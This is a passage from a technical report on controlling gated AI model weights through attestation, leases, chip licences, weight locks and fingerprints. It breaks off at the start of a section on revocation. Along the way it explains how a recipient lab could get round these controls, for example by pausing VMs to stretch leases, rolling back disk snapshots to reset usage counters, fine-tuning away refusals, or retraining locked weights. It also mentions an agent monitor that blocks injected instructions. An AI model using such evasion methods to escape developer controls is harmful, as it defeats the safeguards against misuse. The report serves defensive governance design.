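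Usually, a cloud customer administers the confidential virtual machine and wants to keep the cloud company out. With a gated model, the customer must not see the weights either. If laboratory 12's staff could log in to the virtual machine with full privileges, they could copy its memory despite the encryption around it.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that addresses this threat. A module inside the virtual machine's operating system measures each AI application as it runs, and a separate service gives decryption keys only to applications that pass. The system also disables memory dumping, which administrators could otherwise use to copy an application's data. A developer could go further by approving only virtual machines in which nobody can log in as an administrator, but the laboratory would then find it harder to fix faults on its own.

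Attestation also doesn't show why someone wants to use the model. If Laboratory 12 ran unmodified software on approved hardware, the broker would have no reason to refuse it the key, even if the laboratory intended to ask the model to help design a weapon.

However, attestation could help a developer keep safeguards in place. If the approved serving software contained a filter for dangerous requests, removing the filter would change the measurement, and the altered software would not receive the key. The developer could also approve only software that cannot train the model further, so that the laboratory could not train away the model's refusals. The filter would still make mistakes, and unless the software sent reports to the developer, nobody outside the laboratory would see repeated attempts to get around the filter. A hospital with patient records might reject software that sent such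 reports.

Duddu and colleagues built a more elaborate safeguard for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending an email or running a command. A monitor inside the TEE compares each action with a policy and blocks any the policy doesn't allow. They tested it on Intel TDX with an H100 and report an overhead below 1%. But they designed it to stop attackers who plant instructions in outside material, such as a web page the agent reads, rather than users who make harmful requests themselves. The monitor also relies on another language model to judge whether an action complies with regulations.

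### Which machines qualify

GPU protection works only with a processor that supports confidential virtual machines, so laboratory 12 would need both. Support for using several GPUs in confidential mode has changed quickly. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s in their test server but could use only one in confidential mode. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still listed the newer B200 for single-GPU use only. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists it for several GPUs as well, and NVIDIA gives the maximum as eight for the B200 and B300.

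The older Hopper GPUs can also work in groups, through a mode called Protected PCIe. This mode leaves the fast NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted, according to Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor. The newer Blackwell systems, including the B200 and B300, encrypt those connections.

| Hardware | One GPU | Several GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Supported | Supported, but links between GPUs are unencrypted |
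| B200 and B300 | Supported | Up to eight, with encrypted links |
| RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Supported | Not listed |
| Consumer cards | Not supported | Not supported |

Multi-GPU support matters because many models don't fit on one chip. The 140-gigabyte model in the running example would need at least two 80-gigabyte H100s, and the weights and intermediate results would then be exposed to anyone able to tap the links between the chips. One B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the model with about 40 gigabytes left over. A version compressed to 35 gigabytes would fit on a single H100.

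Recipients such as universities and hospitals could keep these machines in their own buildings instead of renting them from a cloud company. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a suitable Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX Pro 6000 cards, each protected separately. CoreWeave, a cloud company, plans to offer confidential computing on NVIDIA's next-generation eight-GPU Rubin systems, which it expects to receive in the last quarter of 2026.

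The most important gap in attestation is its lack of support for consumer cards. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* states that NVIDIA's attestation needs data-centre hardware and does not cover consumer Blackwell cards. That rules out the home computers on which people run many image models. A developer could restrict a new image model to attested servers, but would lose most of the hobbyists and small studios that use such models legitimately.

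*Amulet* (2025) proposes a way to protect models on smaller devices without needing a confidential GPU. A TEE in the main processor receives the key after attestation, decrypts the model and disguises the weights mathematically before sending them to an ordinary GPU. The device's owner can read the disguised weights, so security depends on how hard it is to recover the original weights from them.

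*Tessera* (2026) would instead build protection into the chips of small devices. The developer encrypts a model's key K and a hash of the approved application, H, with the public key P of one particular chip:

B = Encrypt(P, K and H)

Only that chip can open B, and a protected part of the chip checks that the application matches H before using K. The formula contains no challenge or expiry date, so a developer that wanted to withdraw access would have to add another check. Tessera is only a proposed design and would not help with the consumer GPUs people already own.

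### How much slower the model runs

NVIDIA and a team at a company called Confidential.ai have each measured how confidential mode affects the performance of Blackwell GPUs. Both may have an interest in the results. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai ran the same models with the protections on and off on one server with eight B200s. NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on B300s, with between 4 and 256 requests running at once.

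| Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA, inputs of 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA, inputs of 8,192 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one GPU, adapted software | Usually under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

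NVIDIA claims in its summary that performance is nearly identical, at "up to 98%" of normal speed. Its table includes results as low as 92.5%, so a buyer should expect a slowdown of several per cent under some loads. Asad and Grunseid's figures for four and eight GPUs come from a favourable case in which the model wrote long answers. When they limited answers to 256 tokens, the slowdown on eight GPUs rose to about 14%.

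The much larger slowdown with standard software comes mostly from how the software sends commands and waits for data, not from the work of encryption. Each command sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In other tests, the GPU sat idle while the software waited for encrypted data to come back, and Asad and Grunseid largely eliminated that wait by changing the serving software. A developer would have to include these changes in the version it approves, because laboratory 12 could not add them later without changing the measurement.

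Loading is also slower. Encrypted transfers to a GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with about 52 without encryption. At those speeds, the 140-gigabyte model would take 14 to 40 seconds to reach the GPU instead of 3, still much less than the four minutes estimated earlier for loading it in the CryptoTensors format. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes, but NVIDIA says it is typically a one-time step at start-up that adds no delay to later requests.

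The slowdown could be greater for models that need more than one server. Eight B200s have a combined usable memory of about 1,460 gigabytes, enough for roughly 700 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, with little room for anything else. Beyond that size, GPUs in different servers must exchange data, and confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that normally make this fast. The data instead goes through the processors and the slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make such systems harder to build, but they did not measure the slowdown.

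## What do execution tokens control once the model is running?

An execution token is a signed permission to run a model, or to use a chip, for only a set time or a set amount of work. It therefore gives the developer continued control after the broker has sent the key, which attestation does not.

### What a token contains

No standard format exists for these tokens, but one for laboratory 12 might contain the following:

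| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the 140-gigabyte model's weights | Prevents use of the token for another model |
| Machine | Public key of one attested server | Prevents use on another server |
| Expiry | 18:00 on Tuesday | Limits how long the permission lasts |
| Permitted use | 10,000 queries | Limits how much the laboratory can do in that time |
| Token number | 4,817 | Prevents the laboratory from using the token twice |
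| Signature | Made with the developer's private key | Prevents forgery |

The serving software would check the signature and compare the model and machine with those in the token. It would then answer a query only if

now < T and u < q

Here T is the expiry time, q is the number of permitted queries, and u is the number the laboratory has used. The signature protects T and q from changes, but the laboratory's own server supplies the current time and u. If the laboratory could set the clock back to Monday or reset the count to zero, it would never need another token.

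The broker could put the correct time in each token, but the server would still have to measure how much time had passed since then. Whoever runs the physical server can pause a virtual machine. If the virtual machine's clock stopped during each pause, the laboratory could spread a token's 24 hours over several weeks.

A counter has a similar weakness. If the software saved the count to an ordinary disk, the laboratory could copy the disk after 100 queries, use the other 9,900, and then restore the copy to get those queries back. Signing the saved count would not help, because the signature on the old copy would still be valid. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposes storing the number of the last licence in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore. The chip would then accept only licences with higher numbers.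 However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If it had 100 and blew one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life.

A chip without suitable memory could instead send a new random challenge with each request, as the key broker does, and accept only a licence signed for that challenge. But the owner could no longer collect licences in advance, and would have to contact the issuer every time the chip restarted.

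Collecting tokens in advance is a risk, because laboratory 12 could stockpile them before the developer discovered its misuse. An expiry date on each token prevents this. Petrie's licences specify an amount of use but no expiry date, so he suggests that the issuer ask for attested evidence that the owner has used its old licences before granting more.

### Leases and the problem of wiping a key

A lease is a token that lapses unless the recipient renews it. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) uses leases, and a server whose lease lapses must stop serving the model and wipe its key.

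The developer can therefore shut out laboratory 12 without having to get a shutdown command through to its server. A laboratory that wanted to keep the model could block such a command by unplugging the network cable, but that would also stop it from renewing its lease.

In his article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Siddique explains that deployment teams have to connect the renewal mechanism to a suitable time source and to the software loop that handles requests. Otherwise, one part of the program could record that the lease had lapsed while another kept serving the model.

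He also notes that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory. A program can empty the variable that held the key and report success, while the original 32 bytes stay in memory until something overwrites them. Other copies may remain, for example in a buffer that received the key from the network. A software test that checked only for the "wiped" state would not detect any of these copies.

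Erasing every copy of the key would still leave the decrypted model in GPU memory, so the software also has to clear those 140 gigabytes of weights. Shutting down the server is more reliable than overwriting memory piece by piece, because GPU memory loses its contents without power. The shutdown also erases the temporary key that encrypts the virtual machine's memory.

The developer can't confirm any of this from a distance. A server that has wiped its key stops sending renewal requests, but so does one that the laboratory has disconnected and taken apart. The server could send a signed statement that it had erased everything, but that statement would be only as reliable as the software that made it, and it wouldn't show whether a copy had already left the machine. Attestation gives the developer some reason to expect the erasure to happen, because it shows that the server started with software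 the developer had reviewed.

### How long should a lease last?

A short lease removes a revoked laboratory sooner, but it also gives the developer less time to repair a broken key broker. Let D be the time the developer takes to detect misuse and revoke approval, and L the length of the lease. If laboratories renew each lease as it runs out, and revocation comes at a random moment during a lease, then

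average exposure = D + L/2

longest exposure = D + L

If leases last 24 hours and misuse takes 30 days to detect, laboratory 12 could misuse the model for 30.5 days on average and 31 at most. Detection time makes up 98% of that average. Cutting the lease to one hour would shorten the average by only 11.5 hours, while detecting the misuse in 15 days would shorten it by 15 days.

A lease fails closed, meaning the model stops if the server can't complete the check. If the broker went offline for 30 hours, every 24-hour lease would run out before it returned, and all 200 laboratories would lose the model, including the 199 that had done nothing wrong. The leases would have an average of 12 hours left when the outage began, so the average laboratory would lose about 18 hours of use, for a total of 3,600 laboratory-hours.

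If the outage is shorter than the lease, some laboratories avoid it altogether. An outage of B hours stops a fraction B/L of laboratories, where L is the lease length in hours, and those laboratories lose B/2 hours on average. The table compares four lease lengths, still assuming 30 days to detect misuse and a 30-hour outage.

| Lease | Average exposure | Longest exposure | Laboratories stopped | Laboratory-hours lost |
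|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30.0 days | 30.0 days | 200 | 5,900 |
| 24 hours | 30.5 days | 31 days | 200 | 3,600 |
| 7 days | 33.5 days | 37 days | About 36 | About 540 |
| 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | About 8 | About 125 |

On these figures, a weekly lease looks better than a daily one because it cuts the loss from the outage by 85% while adding 10% to the average exposure. A daily lease looks better if the developer learns of a problem quickly. If laboratory 12 reported a break-in within an hour, the intruder would have access for an average of 13 hours under a daily lease, 12 of them because of the lease, compared with 3.5 days under a weekly one.

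The developer could also have servers renew halfway through a 24-hour lease. Each server would then always have at least 12 hours left, so a 10-hour outage would not interrupt any of them. But a laboratory whose access was revoked would keep the model for 18 hours on average instead of 12. A second broker would reduce outages without extending that access, although it would give thieves another place to steal the key from.

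A limit on use can reduce the harm during the 30 days before detection. At 10,000 queries a day, laboratory 12 could make about 305,000 queries in 30.5 days. With an image model, those queries could produce that many abusive images, so a lower limit would reduce the number of victims. A lower limit would do less to stop someone designing a weapon, who might need only a few dozen useful answers. Some designs require permission for every query and build the check into the model itself.

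### Licences for chips

WCM's lease covers a particular model on an approved server. Other proposals would license the chip, whatever model it runs. Their main purpose is to make smuggled chips useless or to stop unapproved developers from training very powerful models. These proposals are usually called offline licensing, because a chip can check a signed licence without an internet connection. The owner could receive the licence by email or on a storage device.

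*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such a licence to a temporary password. The licence unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows until the owner obtains another. Under the scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body would issue the licences and could halt AI development by refusing to renew them.

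In a 2024 paper for the research organisation RAND, Kulp and colleagues proposed slowing the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the chip's performance would fall to 1% of normal when its licence expired. Kulp and colleagues compared their scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features in a processor the customer already has.

A 99% slowdown would make training impractical, since a 30-day run would take more than eight years. It would do less to prevent misuse of a finished model. The 32-billion-parameter model in the CryptoTensors test produced about 43 tokens per second. If its speed fell by 99%, it would still write a 500-token answer in about 19 minutes. That delay would ruin a commercial service, but it would not stop someone who was willing to wait for instructions for a weapon.

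Petrie's firmware design stops the chip completely. His example licence allows one chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would take about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
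3. It records the number and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

An owner who switches the chip off loses whatever remains on the current licence. Petrie accepts this inconvenience because saving the remainder would require memory that the chip could rewrite but the owner could not.

This design is attractive because it could be deployed quickly. Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, then install it on existing chips as a firmware update. He inferred from NVIDIA's public documents that the H100 already had the most important security features, including a check that blocks modified firmware and protection against reinstalling an older version. The manufacturer would still have to persuade or compel owners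 to install an update that restricts their chips. Petrie suggested tying the update to warranties or to permission to buy more chips.

Someone with the right equipment could also attack the hardware that enforces the firmware's rules. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each controls a simple but essential function, such as sending data left or right, and disables it whenever the block's allowance is zero. A block starts with no allowance, generates a random number, and adds to its allowance only after receiving a licence signed for that number. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

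Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In the main version of the design, the blocks contain only the issuer's public key, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find nothing they could use to forge a licence. A chip used for attestation, by contrast, has to contain a private key.

The issuer's private key becomes the more valuable target. A thief could use it to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several organisations to sign together. He also recommends licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection or carry licences in by hand. The security blocks must still send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to request new licences, which could worry the owner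 of a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more flexible design. It would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could inspect, block or encrypt all data entering or leaving the chip. The second processor's rules would be programmable. One rule might require a current licence for computations above a certain size, and another might block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret data stored inside and blow fuses that permanently disabled the chip.

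### Why a chip licence cannot recognise a dangerous model

A chip licence that counts cycles or operations contains no information about the model. If laboratory 12 used a LoRA add-on to train away a model's refusals, it could merge the add-on into the weights. The merged matrix, W + BA, has the same number of entries as the original matrix W, so the chip performs the same number of multiplications and additions for each token. The merge changes only the values of the weights, which the meter doesn't measure.

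Measuring more of the chip's activity would help only a little. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power consumption and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but in data centres where nobody was trying to hide the training. A model that designs vaccines and one that designs toxins could have the same size and structure, and would then look alike to such a classifier.

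The chip would have to identify which weights it was running. Petrie mentions licences for specific weights as future work, and Petrie and colleagues would allow weights to be encrypted so that only particular devices could use them. A developer could use this encryption to gate its own model, much as WCM does, but the same chip could still run an unencrypted model from somewhere else. To prevent that, someone would have to give the chip a list of banned or permitted models. A list of banned hashes would miss altered copies, just as a registry would. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but every researcher who trained a new model would need permission before running it.

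A chip licence has one advantage over a token for a model. If laboratory 12 leaked the readable weights, recipients could run them with software that didn't require a token. But they would still need a licence for their chips if every suitable chip required one. That condition is far from being met, since people could run many models on chips sold years ago or on ordinary gaming cards.

### How ready the hardware is

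Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative. "Near-term" means that engineers could build a mechanism without basic research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. These are the ratings most relevant to execution tokens:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
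| Metering computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D |
| Renewable licences checked by attestation | Near-term on existing TEEs; requires R&D to resist a state with physical access |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically, because many states would object |
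| Licensing of computation | Currently deployable as a legal reporting duty; requires R&D if hardware enforces it |

The ratings come from a review of published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious assessment. Ansari's statement that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support several GPUs at once is out of date, because NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight. This strengthens the case for renewable licences on existing TEEs, the category closest to WCM's leases. It adds little to the case for off-switches, which need new circuits in the chip.

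The more optimistic proposals are also unfinished. Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a demonstration of their second processor from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but said it was not intended to meet all their security requirements. A 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues at the think tank CNAS sketches a security module that would block a chip without a current licence. Ansari cites their estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully. Another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. A developer that started gating a model in 2026 would therefore have to rely on leases enforced by existing TEEs for at least five years.

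## Can the lock be built into the weights themselves?

The brokers, leases and licences described so far control a model from outside, so they offer little protection once someone leaks the readable weights. Some researchers have tried to lock the weights themselves, so that a copied model works badly or not at all without a key. Most of them want to protect commercial models, and they have tested their locks mainly on small models that classify images or short texts.

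### Withholding 5% of the weights

A neural network's performance often depends heavily on a small share of its weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, use this to build a lock called AdaLoc. The developer adds up the absolute values of the weights in each neuron, one of the small units that make up the network, and selects the 5% of neurons with the highest totals. The positions and values of their weights form the key:

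κ = {(i, vᵢ) : i is in S}

Here S is the set of selected positions, and vᵢ is the weight at position i. The developer locks the model by setting the weights at these positions to zero, and an authorised user unlocks it by restoring their original values.

Earlier locks of this kind often failed when someone updated the model, because further training changed weights throughout the network and restored its abilities. With AdaLoc, the developer updates only the weights in the key. The other 95% never change, so the developer can distribute an update by sending authorised users a new key. For the 140-gigabyte model in the running example, the key would be about 7 gigabytes, or about 200 million times the size of a 32-byte encryption key.

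Wang and colleagues chose the key for ResNet-152, an image classifier, while it was set up to recognise handwritten digits, then adapted the locked model to harder tasks. They gave an attacker all the locked weights, the model's structure and up to 20% of each task's data, and measured how much accuracy the attacker could recover by retraining.

| Task | With the key | Without the key | After retraining without the key | Random guessing |
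|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 types of clothing | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 10% |
| 10 types of object | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% | 10% |
| 100 types of object | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1% |

On the last task, three earlier locks left the adapted model with 76% to 87% accuracy without the key. AdaLoc also worked on BERT, a language model used here to sort news articles into four categories. BERT's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 25.3% without the key.

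Wang and colleagues tested no generative models, so their results don't show how well the lock would protect a chatbot or an image generator. They acknowledge that such models' abilities may be spread more widely across the weights. Retraining was the only attack they tried, and they did not analyse an attacker who exploits the rule for choosing the key. They cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to reconstruct the missing weights exactly, but a thief needs only values that work well enough.

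Authorised users may also lose some accuracy. When Wang and colleagues updated only AdaLoc's key, a model called DeBERTa scored 66.2% on a test of sentiment in tweets, compared with 74.5% when they updated every weight. They nevertheless describe AdaLoc's updates as fully comparable to ordinary ones. They did not measure the computation needed to run the model, although a model with its weights restored should run at normal speed.

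As with a re-encrypted file, a new key does not revoke an old one, because laboratory 12 could still combine its old key with the unchanged 95% of the weights. Wang and colleagues leave revocation to future work.

### Tying a model to particular hardware

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) use differences between chips instead of a separate key. They assume the attacker has the locked weights and knows the model's structure, but has no access to the authorised hardware.

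Their soft locks make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware. Chips differ in the number formats they handle efficiently, and some run faster when many weights are zero. The developer trains the model to work in an authorised configuration, a, and fail in an unauthorised one, u, by minimising

loss = L(a) + λ(ε − L(u))²

L(a) and L(u) measure the model's errors in the two configurations. The first term keeps the model accurate where the developer allows it to run. The second pushes errors in the other configuration toward a high target, ε, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

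Clifford and colleagues locked an image classifier, ResNet-50, against pruning, which speeds up a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. The locked model was 94% accurate before pruning but only 10% accurate, no better than guessing, after they pruned half its weights. An unlocked model lost 6 percentage points from the same pruning. Locks based on number formats were less reliable. When the researchers tried to separate two 8-bit formats, accuracy fell to 50% in the authorised format and was only 7 points lower in the unauthorised one.

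Creating a soft lock took about one hour on a GPU, and the lock did not slow the model on the right hardware. Retraining for about five passes through the training data recovered most of the accuracy of image models locked against 50% pruning. Retraining did not fully restore models locked against lighter pruning. A less demanding attack also recovered substantial accuracy in some cases.

An attacker could avoid the loss of accuracy altogether by imitating the authorised configuration in software, but the model would run more slowly. When the researchers tested this on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, its speed fell from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second in one test and from 3,505 to 1,865 in another. A company selling a stolen model would notice its costs nearly double, but someone who wanted instructions for a weapon could wait for the slower output, as they could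 with a slowed chip.

Hard locks encrypt the weights with a key computed from the hardware, which Clifford and colleagues call a hardware fingerprint. The authorised machine recomputes the fingerprint when it loads the model. A small image classifier, ResNet-18, was 95.4% accurate with the correct fingerprint and 10% accurate with any other. Decryption took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time at loading and added none afterwards. The lock's security depends on how hard the fingerprint is to guess or reproduce.

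| Source of the fingerprint | Possible values | Machines that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Time the chip takes to add a set of numbers | At most 2²⁰, or about 1 million | Those with the same or closely related GPUs |
| Small rounding errors in a calculation | Not measured | Usually those with the same GPU model and software |
| State of the chip's memory when it starts | More than 2²⁵⁶ | Can be unique to one chip |

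Clifford and colleagues rate the cost of defeating the timing lock as high, but by their own figures it does not seem high for a small model. At 0.3 seconds per guess, one processor could try every value in 3.6 days. They also developed an encoding that makes wrongly decrypted weights look plausible, so the attacker has to run the model to check each guess. That would extend the search to about 16 days, and testing a larger model would take longer. But an attacker could skip the search by buying the same type of GPU. The timing value for an H100 also changed between software versions, so a routine update could lock out an honest laboratory.

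The memory-based fingerprint would be far too hard to guess, but Clifford and colleagues note in a 2025 poster that it needs firmware support that is currently missing. In their paper, they state that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that they intend the locks to supplement encryption and trusted hardware.

### Permission for every query

OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal), the proposal by Cheng and colleagues introduced earlier, is more ambitious. Anyone could download an OML model, but it would give useful answers only to queries its owner had approved. According to their slides, the proposal began as a white paper for Sentient, a startup combining AI and cryptocurrency technology. This helps explain why the proposal emphasizes charging for each use.

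An ordinary model M turns an input x into an output M(x). The OML version, M*, also needs a permission, p. The user sends the owner h(x), which might be a hash of the query, and the owner uses a secret key k to return

pₓ = Sign(h(x), k)

Cheng and colleagues define a successful lock by three conditions:

d(M*(x, pₓ), M(x)) ≤ u

d(M*(x, p), M(x)) > r, if p is invalid

T* ≤ (1 + c)T

Here d measures the difference between two outputs, and r is larger than u. The first condition keeps authorised answers close to the original model's, and the second makes unauthorised answers noticeably worse. The third limits the extra computation, where T and T* are the amounts needed to run the original and locked models. If c were 0.1, permission checks could add at most 10%.

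The attacker can inspect and change every part of M* and obtain permission for N queries. The lock must still prevent the attacker from building a working model that needs no permission, or from forging permission for a new query.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no lock can meet this standard if the attacker has unlimited permissions and computing power, because the attacker can train an imitation on the answers. For one common way of training an imitation, the number of answers that would be enough grows in proportion to

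(D + log(1/δ)) / e²

where D measures the complexity of the model, e is the error the attacker will accept, and δ is the chance that the attempt fails. Halving the acceptable error therefore quadruples this number. The owner has to keep N below it, but doing so doesn't guarantee safety, since another attack might need fewer answers. Someone who wanted only the model's dangerous abilities might also need to imitate only a small part of its behaviour.

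They also argue that OML would be possible with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody can tell which one produced a given scrambled version. Their proof appears to have a gap, because an attack that worked equally well on both scrambled programs would not break that guarantee. The technique is also far too slow for large models.

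Misuse is also hard to detect under OML if the owner receives only a hash of each query. The owner can count laboratory 12's queries and refuse the next one, but it can't tell whether the laboratory is asking about vaccines or toxins. To screen the queries, the owner would have to read them, and a hospital would lose much of the privacy it gained by running the model locally.

Cheng and colleagues describe five ways to build an OML model:

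| Construction | How it controls use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Mixes the permission check into the model's code | A skilled attacker can eventually remove it |
| TEE | Checks permission inside protected hardware | Users must trust the chip maker |
| Encrypted computation | The owner decrypts only approved answers | Very slow |
| Melange | Protects part of the model with a TEE or encryption and obfuscates the rest | An attacker can train a replacement for the protected part |
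| OML 1.0 | Uses hidden questions and answers to detect unreported use | Acts only after the use has happened |

The estimated cost of attacking Melange is the price per query multiplied by the number of queries needed, plus the cost of training a replacement. An owner could set the price high enough that a competitor would find it cheaper to pay for normal use, but a state that wanted a dangerous model might pay for the attack anyway.

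### What an approved recipient can still do

An authorised user's machine normally has to hold a working model at some point. If laboratory 12 writes AdaLoc's missing values back into the weights, it has an ordinary 140-gigabyte model that it can give to anyone. A hard lock has the same problem because the server decrypts the weights before using them. A soft-locked model stays locked, but the laboratory could share it with anyone who had similar hardware or would accept a slower model.

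These locks therefore restrict outsiders more than dishonest recipients. Ordinary file encryption already keeps outsiders from using a copied file, without leaving them 95% of the weights to retrain. The locks have some practical advantages, such as AdaLoc's smaller updates, but they don't remove the need to hide the working model from its recipient.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping AdaLoc's key in trusted hardware, a TEE, so that a copy of the locked model is of little use elsewhere. They note that TEEs on small devices typically give applications only about 10 megabytes of protected memory. At 2 bytes per weight, that would hold the key for a model with about 100 million parameters, far below the 70 billion in the running example. The TEEs in servers have much more memory, but a server that can keep the entire model in its TEE has less need for AdaLoc. Wang and colleagues do not analyze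 attacks on the TEE itself.

Cheng and colleagues considered TEEs impractical for large models because they believed that GPUs with this protection were not yet on sale. Such GPUs are now available, so the TEE version of OML is more realistic than they suggested. That version could also stop laboratory 12 at its next query instead of when its lease expired. However, if every query needed fresh permission, any broker outage would immediately stop all 200 laboratories.

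### Tracing a leak with model fingerprints

A developer that can't prevent a leak may still be able to trace it. A model fingerprint is a secret question paired with an unusual answer, which the developer trains the model to give. An investigator who asks the question and gets that answer has evidence that the model is the developer's or derived from it.

OML 1.0 uses these fingerprints to enforce a licence. A company that wants to offer the model to customers puts down a deposit and agrees to obtain permission for every query. Testers then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the company gives a secret answer without having obtained permission, it loses money from its deposit. If it fails to report a fraction α of its queries, the chance that n tests catch it is

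1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A company that hid 10% of its queries would have a 99.5% chance of failing at least one of 50 tests, assuming it couldn't recognise the test questions and that its model still gave the secret answers.

Cheng and colleagues embedded about 1,000 fingerprints in a model with about 7 billion parameters and found little loss of accuracy. When they embedded up to 2,000, roughly half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. Their slides cite another experiment that put 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without reducing its usefulness.

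To trace leaks, the developer could put a different set of fingerprints in each laboratory's copy. If laboratory 12's copy had 100 and half survived later training, an investigator with access to the leaked model would still have about 50 to find. But then the developer could no longer give every laboratory the same encrypted file. A match would also show only whose copy had leaked, not whether the laboratory had shared it deliberately or someone had stolen it.

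A determined recipient could weaken the evidence. Cheng and colleagues warn that training a new model on the old one's answers can remove fingerprints, and that several recipients might combine their copies to hide the source. Revealing the secret questions to prove a case also lets others block them. Verifying ownership without revealing the questions remains an open problem.

Fingerprints are better suited to protecting revenue than to preventing dangerous use, because a tester posing as a customer would never encounter a laboratory that misused the model privately. In their slides, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that, under OML 1.0, nobody can withdraw access from a company that already has the model. They also argue that high-risk uses need control in advance because "harm cannot be monetized".

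### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption would let laboratory 12 run the model without ever having readable weights. It allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers and obtain an encrypted result. In simplified form, for two numbers a and b,

Decrypt(Encrypt(a) + Encrypt(b)) = a + b

Decrypt(Encrypt(a) × Encrypt(b)) = a × b

The plus and multiplication signs on the left stand for special operations on encrypted data. A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so the laboratory could run an encrypted model on an encrypted question as follows:

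1. The developer encrypts the weights with a public key and keeps the matching private key.
2. The laboratory encrypts its question with the same public key.
3. The laboratory's server runs the model and produces an encrypted answer.
4. The developer checks that the laboratory has permission, then decrypts the answer and returns it.

This would answer the objection about dishonest recipients because laboratory 12's server would never hold a readable, working model. The laboratory could give the encrypted weights to someone else, but that person would still need the developer to decrypt each answer. If the developer revoked access, the weights on the laboratory's disk would be useless.

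The difficulty is the extra computation, which Cheng and colleagues put at 1,000 to 100,000 times the normal amount. Their later slides give a figure of about 1,000 times for the best current software. A 500-token answer that took the model in the CryptoTensors test about 12 seconds would take more than three hours on the same hardware with 1,000 times the computation, and about 13 days with 100,000 times.

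Accuracy may also suffer. Some forms of this encryption work only with whole numbers, so the developer would have to round the weights. Others can only approximate the parts of a model that are not additions and multiplications. Functional encryption, a related technique, lets users see the result of an approved calculation without asking the developer to decrypt it, but it supports too few kinds of calculation for large models.

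The developer would also see every answer it decrypted. That could help it detect misuse, but a hospital might not want an outside company to see its patients' diagnoses. The laboratory could still train an imitation on the answers, so the developer would have to limit queries. Hosted access would give the developer similar control with a small fraction of the computation, although the developer would have to receive the questions as well as the answers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that homomorphic encryption is not feasible for full-scale language models today.

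## How is access revoked, and how well has revocation worked elsewhere?

Because there is no practical lock inside the weights, the developer can end laboratory 12's access only by refusing its next request for a key or a lease. Web browsers, Windows and Blu-ray players all depend on refusals of this kind, and have done so for long enough that we can see where such refusals fail.

### What the developer can revoke

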